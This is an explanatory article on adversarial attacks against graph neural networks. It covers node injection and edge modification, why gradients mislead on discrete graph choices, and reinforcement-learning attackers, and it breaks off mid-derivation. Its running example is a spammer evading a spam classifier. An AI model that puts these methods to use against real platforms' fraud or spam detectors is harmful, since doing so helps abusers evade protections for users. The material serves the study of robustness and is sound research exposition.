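# Reinforcement-learning attacks on graph neural networks: learned edge samplers, Gumbel-softmax and unsmooth feedback

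## Graph neural networks and what an attacker may change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of items and the links between them, such as users and their friendships, papers and their citations, or products that customers buy together. The items are the nodes of a graph and the links are its edges. The network computes a list of numbers, called a representation, for each node by repeatedly combining the node's numbers with those of its neighbours. Platforms use GNNs to recommend products and to find fraud or spam.

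A GNN's prediction for a node depends partly on the node's neighbours, so anyone who can add a neighbour has some influence over that prediction. Dai, Li and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (2018) that adding or deleting a few edges can mislead a GNN. They trained their attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries changes to the graph and receives a reward when the classifier errs. A review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), credits them with the first use of reinforcement learning against graph classifiers whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. Later researchers used the same approach to add whole nodes.

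### One layer of a graph convolutional network

The usual task is node classification. Every node has a vector of features, a few nodes also have a known class, and the network must predict the class of the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled documents per class, together with the features and links of all documents. Their graph convolutional network (GCN) is the victim model, the trained network under attack, in much of the literature. One layer of it computes

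$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $A$ is the adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for each of the $N$ nodes, a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere.
- $\tilde{A} = A + I_N$ adds the identity matrix $I_N$, which links each node to itself so that its own features count.
- $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds, for each node $i$, the number $\tilde{d}_i$ of its neighbours plus one.
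- $H^{(l)}$ has one row per node, the representation that enters layer $l$. At the start $H^{(0)} = X$, the matrix of features.
- $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, the same for all nodes.
- $\sigma$ is an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0.

For a single node $i$, the layer multiplies the rows of $i$ and its neighbours by $W^{(l)}$, weights the row of each node $j$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$, adds the rows up and applies $\sigma$. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and end with a softmax, which turns the node's final row into class probabilities. The class with the highest probability is the prediction. With two layers, the prediction for a node depends on nodes up to two steps away. Other GNNs weight the neighbours differently (the graph attention network, GAT, learns the weights), but they follow the same scheme, known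 as message passing.

A new neighbour adds a term to this sum and shrinks the weight of every term already there. Suppose a target node has two neighbours with three edges each, and an attacker attaches a new node that has no other edge. The target's $\tilde{d}$ rises from 3 to 4, while the new node's is 2. The new node's row therefore enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$, about 32% of the total weight. The weight of the target's own row drops from 1/3 to 1/4, so the new node now counts for more than the target does. If the target had 99 such neighbours instead of two, the new node's share would be about 1.4%. This fits an observation by Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, that nodes with many neighbours usually resist attack better.

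To change a class, the attacker needs both to place the new node where it has enough weight and to give it features that, after multiplication by $W$, point towards a wrong class.

### The false account

Suppose a social network uses a GNN to label accounts as spam or genuine, and a spammer wants to change the label of one account, the target node. Adding or removing friendships between other users is called edge modification, or graph modification if the spammer also alters node features, such as those users' profiles. Either attack requires control over other people's accounts or the platform's database. In node injection, the spammer opens a new account, fills in its profile and links it to existing users, which requires neither kind of control. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022) use the spam case in *Let Graph be the Go Board* to argue that node injection is more feasible. Their reinforcement-learning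 attacker is called G2A2C.

In matrix form the difference is plain. Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, write the graph after an injection as

$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} A & A_a^{\top} \\ A_a & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{bmatrix} X \\ X_a \end{bmatrix}$$

When an attacker injects one node, $A_a$ is a single row of zeros and ones that marks the node's links, and $X_a$ is its feature vector. The original blocks $A$ and $X$ stay the same. Edge modification instead changes entries in $A$ and keeps the matrices the same size.

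Dai and colleagues treated edge modification as the more general problem, since a series of edge changes can reproduce the addition or removal of a node. This is mathematically true, but it ignores whether the attacker has permission to make those changes, which is the reason for studying node injection. The injection literature also makes a convenient assumption, that every link the attacker chooses will be accepted. A friendship needs the consent of both users, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that users tend to accept requests from strangers because they want social influence. The assumption is easier to justify in a citation graph, where a fake paper can cite any real one without consent. Because Kipf and Welling treat citations as undirected links, the citation also changes the representation of the cited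 paper.

### Before or after training

An evasion attack changes the graph given to a trained victim model at prediction time, while a poisoning attack changes the graph used to train the victim. In the spam example, adding the false account is evasion if the platform applies its existing classifier to the account, and poisoning if the platform later trains a new classifier on data that include it.

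Sun and colleagues studied poisoning by an attacker who chooses both the links and the class labels of the injected nodes. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) object that this is hard in practice, because an outsider may not know how the platform assigns labels, let alone be able to get false ones into the training set. They studied evasion instead, as did Ju and colleagues and Lan and Yuan.

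The effect of this choice on measured success is less clear. Ngo and colleagues ran seven edge-modification attacks against both fixed and retrained GCNs on Cora, a graph of scientific papers, changing one edge per target. All seven did better when the model was retrained (poisoning), but by only 0.7 to 4.8 percentage points. These figures do not carry over directly to injected nodes, but they suggest that a fixed model is not much harder to attack than a retrained one.

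### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the victim model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each input. A black-box attacker has neither parameters nor gradients, and can work without them in two ways.

One option is to train a surrogate model, a GNN that stands in for the victim, and use the attacks that work on it against the victim. This needs labelled nodes, which an attacker may not have, as the 2020 review points out. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) gives the attacker the true classes of a small set of nodes for this purpose. Ngo and colleagues call an attacker who knows the training data and labels "gray-box". A surrogate may also differ from the victim. Tao and colleagues built their attacks on a surrogate GCN and tried them on a GAT without seeing any of its outputs. With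 one injected node and one edge, the GAT misclassified 94.6% of targets in a Reddit graph. On Citeseer, another citation graph, it misclassified 36.5%, against 21.1% with no attack.

The attacker can instead query the victim by submitting a changed graph and observing the output. Dai and colleagues distinguish three cases, all of which are called "black-box". In the first, the victim returns a confidence score for its prediction, and in the second, it returns only the predicted label. In the third and most restricted case, the attacker may query some nodes but must then attack others without further queries. G2A2C and the attacker of Lan and Yuan both learn from changes in the victim's classification loss, which they compute from class scores. A spammer on a real platform would more likely learn only whether the account is still blocked, which is a label.

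Query-based attackers know more than their name suggests. Ju and colleagues say the attacker has only the adjacency matrix, the node features and the queries, but on a social network the first two amount to the full friendship graph and every profile. An experimenter can also run the victim model on as many altered copies of the graph as the rules allow, whereas an attacker on a live platform would have to create a false account and its links before querying the model about it.

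### Budgets

An attacker who could add a thousand accounts would hardly need a carefully designed method, so researchers limit the attacker's changes with three budgets, which roughly approximate what would go unnoticed.

The node budget is the number of nodes the attacker may inject per target, and the edge budget is the number of edges each injected node may have. Lan and Yuan always use an injected node's first edge to link it to the target, so an edge budget of one leaves no other edge to choose. The feature budget depends on the kind of feature. For binary features, such as a 1 for each word that occurs in a document, it limits the number of active features (those set to 1). For continuous features, G2A2C limits how far the distribution of generated features may shift from that of real nodes, and Tao and colleagues keep the values between the lowest and highest found in the graph.

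The results are sensitive to how much the attacker may change. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022), a preprint with an earlier version of the attacker called GA2C, sets the edge and feature budgets to the averages of the original graph. One injected node per target lowered the accuracy of a GCN on Cora from 81.5% to 70.8%, and three lowered it to 57.1%. The feature budget can matter as much. Tao and colleagues optimised an injected node separately for each target on Citeseer. They report 95.0% misclassification when the node could have as many active features as the real node with the most, and 87.0% when it could have only the average number.

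### The misclassification rate

The misclassification rate is the share of target nodes that the victim classifies wrongly after the attack. It includes nodes that the victim already misclassified, so it means little without the rate on the clean graph. On Cora, G2A2C reaches 36.3% with one node and one edge. The GCN misclassified 18.4% on the clean graph, so the attack adds 17.9 points. If no wrong prediction became right, the attack succeeded on about 22% of the 81.6% of nodes that were originally classified correctly. On the Reddit graph, the rate rises from 8.5% to 98.7%, so correcting for the clean rate makes little difference.

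An attacker without the true labels can only try to change the victim model's original prediction, and G2A2C receives its bonus for doing so. If that prediction was wrong, a successful attack may correct it.

Ngo and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting only targets that the victim classifies correctly on the clean graph. Their 50 targets are the ten with the most neighbours, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the most confident predictions, the ten with the least confident, and ten chosen at random. Their percentages therefore measure something different from those in the injection papers, even when both are called "misclassification rate". The GA2C preprint reports accuracy instead, which is 100% minus the misclassification rate.

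### A toy victim

A victim small enough to work through by hand helps to keep these terms apart. Each node has one number. The victim averages the numbers of the target and its neighbours, and predicts "positive" if the mean exceeds 0. The target has the value 1 and its two neighbours have 1 and -0.5, so the score is

$$\frac{1 + 1 - 0.5}{3} = 0.5$$

and the prediction is "positive". Now the attacker injects one neighbour with value $x$. The score becomes

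$$\frac{1.5 + x}{4}$$

which is no longer above 0 once $x$ is -1.5 or lower. Unlike a GCN, this victim has a single layer, no learned weights and the same weight for every neighbour.

A white-box attacker can compute the threshold of -1.5 from the formula. An attacker who can query scores sees 0.375 at $x = 0$ and 0.125 at $x = -1$, and can tell that decreasing $x$ lowers the score. An attacker who receives only labels sees "positive" at both points and can't tell from them which way to change $x$.

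Limits on the injected value also change how many nodes the attacker needs. If the value must lie within the range already present, from -0.5 to 1, one node can lower the score only to 0.25. Two nodes at -0.5 lower it to 0.1, and three lower it to 0 and change the prediction. If the value had to be 0 or 1, no number of injected nodes would be enough, because the sum could never fall below 1.5. Real graphs with binary features are easier to attack because they have hundreds or thousands of features, some of which count against the current class.

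### The graphs in the experiments

Five graphs recur in the experiments. In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. In Reddit, the nodes are posts and the classes are communities. In ogbn-products, the nodes are products sold on Amazon, and an edge joins two products that customers buy together. Tao and colleagues cut subgraphs out of Reddit and ogbn-products, and Ju and colleagues reused them.

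| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Feature dimension | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 1,433 | binary |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 6 | 3,703 | binary |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 3 | 500 | continuous |
| Reddit (subgraph) | 10,004 | 41 | 602 | continuous |
| ogbn-products (subgraph) | 10,494 | 35 | 100 | continuous |

Papers that name the same dataset do not always run the same test. Tao and colleagues use only the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes, so their rates and those of G2A2C are for different graphs. The GA2C preprint generates binary features for Pubmed, while the G2A2C paper treats Pubmed's features as continuous.

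The rates near 100% on the Reddit and ogbn-products subgraphs also call for some caution, because the sampling probably contributed to them. Tao and colleagues drew 12,000 nodes at random from Reddit and 55,000 from ogbn-products, then kept the largest connected part of each sample. This sampling drops every link to a node outside the sample, so most nodes keep only some of their neighbours; the average degree they report for the Reddit subgraph is 3.7. A single injected node can easily sway a target with three or four neighbours.

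## Why gradients are unreliable for discrete graph choices

An attacker who has linked a false node to its target on Cora, and may add one more edge, has 2,707 other nodes to choose from. Running the victim model once for each is feasible, but most other attacks have too many options to test them all. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so an attacker who may add or remove edges anywhere has about 6.7 trillion ways to make two changes. For features, there are about $10^{25}$ ways to pick ten active words out of 1,433. A gradient seems to make this search unnecessary, because one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss for every entry of the adjacency and feature matrices.

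### From a slope to an edge

An edge is either present or absent, so each entry of the adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, but the formula for a GCN layer works with any number. An entry of 0.3, for example, would give a neighbour's features less than full weight in the sum. If the entries can take any value from 0 to 1, which is called a continuous relaxation of the adjacency matrix, the loss has a derivative with respect to each entry.

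Let $\mathcal{L}$ be an attack loss, which rises as the victim's prediction gets worse. If the attacker flips the entry $A_{ij}$, adding the edge if it is absent and removing it if it is present, the slope predicts a change of

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx (1 - 2A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

The factor in brackets is 1 for an absent edge and -1 for an existing one. The usual shortcut is to compute this value for all node pairs, flip the pair with the largest value, recompute the gradients on the changed graph, and repeat until the budget runs out. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* that the gradient at an edge's current state can be a poor estimate of the effect of flipping it, and that earlier attacks ignored this.

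### The slope at zero

The toy victim, whose score was 0.5 before the attack, makes the error visible. If the injected node has value $x$ and its edge has weight $w$, the score and its slope are

$$s(w) = \frac{1.5 + wx}{3 + w}, \qquad s'(w) = \frac{3x - 1.5}{(3 + w)^2}$$

For $x = -1.4$, the slope at $w = 0$ is -0.633. At that slope, a full step to $w = 1$ would lower the score to -0.133 and change the class. The actual score at $w = 1$ is $0.1/4 = 0.025$, so the prediction remains "positive". The slope flattens as $w$ grows because the new edge also increases the denominator.

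If the target and its neighbours total $n$ nodes, the slope overstates the effect of a new neighbour by a factor of $(n+1)/n$, which is 4/3 in the example and 1.01 for a target with 99 neighbours. The error is largest for targets with few neighbours, which are also the easiest to sway. But the factor is the same for every candidate value of $x$, so an attacker comparing possible neighbours for one target would still pick the best one and could only misjudge whether it is enough.

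The ranking fails when the attacker compares additions with deletions. Adding a node with value -0.1 has a predicted effect of -0.2 and an actual effect of -0.15. Removing the existing neighbour with value 1 has a predicted effect of -0.167 and an actual effect of -0.25. An attacker who follows the gradient adds the node, although the deletion would do more damage.

Real GNNs have other sources of curvature, such as activation functions and the softmax. Liu and colleagues plotted the gradient for four candidate edges as each edge's weight moved from 0 to 1. The curves were smooth, but the gradient at the edge's current state overestimated the average gradient for three edges and underestimated it for the fourth.

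### Edges that share a node

The shortcut also treats each edge as if no other edge changed. If the attacker gives the toy target two new neighbours with value -1.4, the first lowers the score by 0.475 and the second by only 0.285. Adding the two slopes at zero predicts a drop of 1.27, but the real drop is 0.76.

Interactions between edges can also give a good choice a gradient of zero. Suppose the victim is a two-layer GCN and the attacker has created a false node but not linked it to anything. An edge from the false node to a real node three or more steps from the target has zero gradient, because nothing that far away affects the target's prediction. Once the false node is linked to the target, the same edge puts the real node two steps away, where it can affect the prediction. Lan and Yuan's rule that the first edge always goes to the target avoids this particular problem.

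Attackers can account for most of these interactions by flipping one edge at a time and recomputing the gradients after each flip, but only after they have committed to the earlier edges.

### Rounding

Instead of flipping one edge at a time, an attacker can search for the best fractional weights and convert them to whole edges at the end. The conversion changes the result. Take two separate copies of the toy target, an injected node with value -3.2, and an edge budget of one. With half an edge to each target, both scores fall to

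$$\frac{1.5 - 0.5 \cdot 3.2}{3.5} \approx -0.029$$

and both classes change. A whole edge can go to only one of the targets, so the best real attack changes one class. The relaxed problem promised twice as much as the graph allows.

### The wrong model's gradient

So far the attacker has had the victim's own gradients. Gradients from a surrogate model are less reliable. Liu and colleagues show that they vary even between surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights. They recorded the gradients of two edges over 500 repetitions. The averages were about 0.007 and 0.004, and the edge with the higher average was the better one to attack. But the gradients varied enough that a single training run could rank the two edges in the wrong order. On Citeseer, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the node features was also enough to make an edge's gradient fluctuate.

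The surrogate may also have a different architecture from the victim. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) compared an attack that uses the victim's own gradients with SGA, an earlier attack that chooses edges using a simplified GNN called SGC. The test graph was arXiv, a citation graph of about 169,000 papers, and the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target node had. With a GCN as the victim, the direct attack succeeded on 92% of targets and SGA on 58%. With SGC as the victim, so that SGA's surrogate matched it, the rates were 91% and 83%. This suggests that the mismatch between surrogate and victim accounts for most of the gap on the GCN. The rest may come from SGA's restriction to edges within a small subgraph, which Geisler and colleagues suggest is why their attack does better.

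### Edge discrete sampling

The attack that Liu and colleagues propose, AtkSE, tries to correct the slope at zero without examining every pair of nodes in full. It is a poisoning attack on a victim of unknown architecture, with access to the training labels. For each edge it changes, AtkSE goes through these steps:

1. Train a surrogate GNN on the graph as changed so far.
2. Compute the gradient for every pair of nodes. To reduce noise, average it over five slightly altered copies of the features and add a share of the gradient from the previous round.
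3. Discard the pairs for which the gradient has the wrong sign, such as an absent edge that would help the victim, and keep the 64 pairs with the largest gradients. This is hierarchical candidate selection.
4. Set the weight of each candidate edge to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 in turn, without retraining the surrogate, and average the five gradients. This is edge discrete sampling.
5. Flip the candidate with the largest average in the harmful direction.

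The fourth step approximates an integral. With a step size of $\lambda = 0.2$,

$$g_{uv} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}\,dA_{uv} \;\approx\; \lambda \sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}\right|_{A_{uv} = s\lambda}$$

On the toy victim with $x = -1.4$, the five slopes average -0.448. The predicted score is 0.052, which is close to the true score of 0.025 and has the correct sign.

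The integral of a slope is the total change, so $g_{uv}$ is the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. One could measure this difference exactly by adding the edge and running the surrogate again. Sampling is faster because AtkSE processes 16 candidates at a time, so it needs 20 backward passes for 64 candidates, whereas the exact method needs 64 forward runs. However, all 16 edges in a batch have fractional weights at the same time and can distort each other's gradients. Liu and colleagues argue that this rarely matters, because candidates drawn from all pairs in the graph are unlikely to share a node. That argument does not apply to node injection, where every candidate edge has the injected node at one end.

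Liu and colleagues changed 5% of the edges, retrained the victim, which was either a GCN or GraphSAGE (another common GNN), and measured its accuracy. Cora-ML is a different version of Cora, and Polblogs is a network of political blogs. The table compares AtkSE with Meta-Self, a well-known attack that uses the plain gradient, and with a version of AtkSE without candidate selection and edge discrete sampling. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

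| Graph | Victim | No attack | Meta-Self | AtkSE | AtkSE without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 81.7% | 75.8% | 73.7% | 74.6% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 80.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 84.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Cora-ML | GraphSAGE | 81.9% | 76.3% | 75.4% | 75.2% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 69.9% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Citeseer | GraphSAGE | 69.8% | 60.8% | 60.7% | 61.0% |
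| Polblogs | GCN | 95.4% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 72.4% |
| Polblogs | GraphSAGE | 90.5% | 64.1% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

AtkSE beats Meta-Self in seven of the eight tests, by about 1.3 points on average over all eight. Removing edge discrete sampling weakens the attack, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but this is within the range of the standard deviations over ten runs (0.3 to 1.1 points), and on Cora-ML with GraphSAGE the attack is slightly stronger without it. Carrying gradients over from previous rounds, which addresses the instability of the surrogate, contributes about 0.9 points. Gradient errors therefore do weaken the attack, but correcting them makes only a modest difference in this setting, because Meta-Self already achieves most of the effect with the plain gradient.

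### Projected gradient descent

Other researchers have kept the gradient and changed how they use it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give each pair of nodes a weight $p_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability of flipping that pair. The relaxed graph is

$$A'_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1 - 2A_{ij})\,p_{ij}$$

All weights start small and move together, in the direction that raises the attack loss:

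$$p^{(t)} = \Pi\left[\,p^{(t-1)} + \eta_t \nabla \mathcal{L}\big(p^{(t-1)}\big)\right]$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is a projection, which moves the weights to the nearest point where each lies between 0 and 1 and their sum does not exceed the budget. If the sum is too large, the projection subtracts the same number from every weight and clips the results to between 0 and 1. For example, with a budget of one edge, weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.4 and 0 after a subtraction of 0.3. The method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although the update as written here is gradient ascent.

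After 200 steps, Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs from the final probabilities and keep the most damaging one that stays within the budget. Against a fixed GCN, with 5% of the edges changed, the attack raised the misclassification rate on Cora from 18.2% to 28.0%, compared with 25.2% for a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time. On Citeseer, the rate rose from 28.9% to 36.0%, compared with 34.6% for the greedy attack.

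PGD reduces most of the errors described above. It recomputes the slope at each small step, so it never has to extrapolate all the way from 0 to 1. Because all weights move at the same time, each slope reflects the current fractional weights of the other edges. The attacker also evaluates the final draws on graphs with whole edges, which limits the harm from a fractional solution that overestimates the attack's effect. In the example with two targets, about half of the draws contain one edge and change one class, which is the best possible result. The other draws either include both edges and exceed the budget or include neither and change nothing. Xu and colleagues also use the victim's own gradients, which avoids the errors a surrogate model could introduce.

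### Blocks for large graphs

PGD needs a weight for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues put the memory for such an attack at around 20 GB on Pubmed, and on arXiv the full adjacency matrix alone would take 115 GB. Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), works on a random block of pairs at a time. In each round, it updates the block's weights with a gradient step and a projection, then replaces the pairs whose weight has dropped to zero with new random pairs. If too few weights are zero, it also replaces the pairs with the lowest weights, so that at least half of the block is new each time. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, refines the remaining weights, and draws whole edges from them.

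This leaves most pairs untested. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) describes a run of PR-BCD on the arXiv graph, which has about 14 billion node pairs. With blocks of one million pairs and 200 rounds of replacement, the attack could have tested at most 1.4% of them. The victim was Cosine-GCN, a GCN with a built-in defence that had held up fairly well against an attack not designed for it. Under PR-BCD it did slightly worse than an undefended GCN. Presumably a large graph contains so many harmful edges that an attacker does not need the best ones.

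Geisler and colleagues also provide evidence in favour of simply flipping the entries with the largest gradients. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, this greedy attack lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.1%. PGD lowered it to 66.2% and PR-BCD to 64.5%, so the relaxation brought no advantage here. The choice of loss mattered much more. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the greedy attack lowered accuracy only to 73.6%, because it used much of its budget on nodes that the GCN already misclassified. The 64.1% came from a loss that counts only the nodes that are still classified correctly. Some failures that look like unreliable gradients may therefore come from an accurate gradient of the wrong loss. This is less of a problem for an attacker with a single target node, who has no other nodes to waste the budget on.

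Both methods remain in use. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extends PR-BCD to attacks on the training graph, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to graphs in which several edges can join the same two nodes. Geisler and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one, and that the victim must be at least approximately differentiable.

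### Victims without a slope

Graph transformers often fail the second condition. Every node can use information from every other node, and the model receives information about the edges through additional inputs. Graphormer, for example, has a table with one learned vector for each possible number of neighbours. A node with a fractional edge might have 3.4 neighbours, which has no entry in the table.

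To get around this, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, build a relaxed version of each model. For a node with 3.4 neighbours, their relaxed Graphormer mixes 60% of the vector for three neighbours with 40% of the vector for four. They require each relaxation to give exactly the same output as the original model on every graph with whole edges, to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere in between, and not to be much slower or need much more memory.

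With these relaxations, PR-BCD worked well against most of the models. On Reddit Threads, a set of small graphs of users who reply to each other, it was much stronger than a random search with the same number of model evaluations. The exception was SAN, for which edges chosen on an ordinary GCN did more damage than edges chosen with SAN's own relaxed gradient. Foth and colleagues suggest that their approximation may have added noise to the gradient or made the optimisation harder. A surrogate's gradient can therefore be more useful than the victim's if the victim's is too heavily approximated. They also tested node injection on a fake-news dataset, using nodes and features from other graphs, and found that changing 2% of the edges could halve a model's accuracy.

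The first requirement ensures that the relaxed model is correct at both ends of the step, but it does not constrain the slope. In the toy victim, replacing $w$ with $w^2$ would leave the score unchanged at 0 and 1, but the slope at $w = 0$ would be zero for every value of $x$, giving the attacker no information. The slope at an absent edge therefore depends partly on how someone chose to interpolate between 0 and 1, and the real graph provides no basis for that choice. Foth and colleagues acknowledge that how to define and measure a good relaxation is still an open question.

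### When a gradient is a usable guide

Gradients work best for an attacker who has the victim's parameters and can change many edges, because a few bad choices then matter little. Developers who test their own models are in this position, and Geisler and colleagues use this to justify their white-box attacks. An attacker can also get better results by using the gradient only to shortlist edges, then computing the actual loss for each one. This removes the error that comes from relying on the slope at zero for the shortlisted edges, but the attacker will still miss any good edge that the gradient left off the list.

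Gradients work less well for node injection with a small budget. The attacker may have only one or two edges, and the target often has few neighbours, so each edge is a large step, where the slope is least accurate. If the features are fixed and only one edge is left to choose, the attacker can avoid the problem by trying every node. But features and edges depend on each other. In the toy victim, the slope of the score with respect to $x$ is $w/(3+w)$, which is zero when the node has no edge, so the attacker cannot use the gradient to choose a node's features before linking it.

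A black-box attacker without a good surrogate can instead query the victim model with whole edges and complete feature vectors and learn from its outputs. These outputs may change in jumps, but they measure the effect of real changes to the graph rather than fractional edges. Reinforcement learning can use them because it does not require a differentiable reward.

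## The attack as a sequence of rewarded decisions

A spammer who sets up a false account and links it to other users one at a time makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the graph that the next one starts from. Reinforcement learning treats such a problem as a Markov decision process. In a graph attack, its parts are:

- The state $s_t$ is the graph as changed so far, together with the target node.
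- The action $a_t$ is the next change, such as adding an edge or creating a node with certain features.
- The reward $r_t$ is a number that the attacker computes after the action, usually from the victim's answer.
- The return $R_t = \sum_{j=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, r_j$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the last step $T$.
- The discount $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally.
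- The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network.

One complete attack, from the clean graph until the prediction changes or the budget runs out, is an episode.

"Markov" means that the current state contains everything that matters for what happens next. This assumption is reasonable for a graph attack because the victim's prediction depends on the current graph, not on the order in which the attacker added the edges. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* that every intermediate graph still has its original label, since their attack stops as soon as the label changes. The attacker can therefore treat each intermediate graph as a new target. Strictly speaking, the state should also include the remaining budget, because the best next step may depend on how many steps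 are left.

The toy victim's score starts at 0.5. Suppose the attacker attaches two new nodes, one after the other, and gives each the value -1.4 or 1. The attacker receives its only reward after the second node, 1 if the prediction has changed to "negative" and -1 if it is still "positive". One node at -1.4 is not quite enough to change the prediction, but a second one lowers the score to -0.26 and changes it. Every other combination leaves the score above 0. With a discount of 0.9, the return from the first step is 0.9 for the successful pair and -0.9 for the others.

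### Q-learning

Q-learning estimates a value for each action. The value $Q^*(s, a)$ is the return the attacker can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a')$$

In the example, once the first node has the value -1.4, giving the second node the value -1.4 is worth 1 and giving it the value 1 is worth -1. The better option is worth 1, so choosing -1.4 for the first node is worth $0 + 0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.9$. Choosing 1 for the first node is worth -0.9. The choice for the first node therefore gets credit for a success that appears only one step later. A method that looks only at the immediate effect on the label would miss this.

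The attacker does not know these values at the start, so a neural network estimates them. The attacker tries out actions, and training moves each estimate towards the right-hand side of the equation. Most of the time the attacker picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it picks a random one to avoid overlooking a better option. The attacker can store old steps and train on them again, even if the policy has changed since. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method and saves queries. The drawback is that the attacker must compare the values of all available actions to compute the maximum in the equation.

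### The score-function gradient

A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, without estimating a value for each one. Let the policy $\pi_\theta$ have parameters $\theta$, and take an attack with a single step. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)$$

The reward $R(a)$ comes from the fixed victim and does not depend on $\theta$. Because $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \nabla \pi_\theta(a) / \pi_\theta(a)$, the gradient is

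$$\nabla J = \sum_a R(a)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\,R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)\big]$$

The last expression is an average over actions drawn from the policy, so the attacker can estimate it from samples. The attacker draws an action, applies it to the graph, queries the victim, and multiplies the reward by $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a)$. This product is the score-function, or REINFORCE, estimate of the gradient.

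The derivation treats the reward as a plain number, so the attacker differentiates only the logarithm of the policy, which the attacker's own network computes. The victim can therefore be a GCN, a set of hand-written rules or a human moderator, and its answer can jump from one class to another.

The probability of an episode with several steps is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the state-transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the transition terms have zero gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. This leaves one term $R_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ per step, where $R_t$ includes only rewards from step $t$ onwards because an action cannot affect earlier rewards.

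In the toy example, suppose the policy chooses -1.4 with probability $p$ for each node and there is no discount. The attack succeeds with probability $p^2$, so the expected reward is $p^2 - (1 - p^2) = 2p^2 - 1$ and its slope is $4p$. Although each reward is either 1 or -1, the expected reward changes smoothly with $p$, so the attacker can follow its slope and raise $p$.

Xu and colleagues' projected gradient descent requires the victim's gradient on a graph with fractional edges. The score function instead averages over many graphs in which each edge is either present or absent, so the victim never has to process a fractional edge.

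However, the attacker depends on luck to find good actions. At $p = 0.01$, only one toy episode in 10,000 succeeds. If all the attacker's samples fail, they all have the same reward, so they contain no information about which action would be better.

### Why a baseline matters

Score-function estimates can also be very noisy. Take a single binary action, which the policy chooses with probability 0.5. Not taking it earns a reward of 10, and taking it earns 10.6. If the probability is a sigmoid of $\theta$, then $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.5 when the policy takes the action and -0.5 when it does not. A single sample is therefore either

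$$10 \cdot (-0.5) = -5 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 10.6 \cdot 0.5 = 5.3$$

The true gradient is the average of the two, 0.15. Each sample is more than 30 times as large, and half have the wrong sign. The attacker would need to average about 1,200 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

The noise comes from the 10 points that both options share. Subtracting a baseline of 10.3 from each reward gives

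$$(10 - 10.3) \cdot (-0.5) = 0.15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (10.6 - 10.3) \cdot 0.5 = 0.15$$

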